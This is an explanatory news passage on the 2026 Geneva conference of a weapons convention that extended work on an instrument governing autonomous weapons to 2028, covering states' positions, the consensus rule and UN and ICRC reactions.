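The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but states did not agree to negotiate one. On 21 November, after a five-day conference in Geneva, the parties to the convention gave the expert group two more years to work out an instrument. A News reports that the group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

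Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and blamed Russia for most of the obstruction at the talks. The report says both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. This is an outside account of their motives, and a government may have other reasons for its position, such as concern about banning defences that already work.

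Most states support a treaty. In October, 163 backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block agreement. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and urged states to find a way to act on the resolution.

The new deadline is 2028. Until states reach an agreement, the general law on attacks and each government's own policy determine whether an army may return fire without a person judging the strike.
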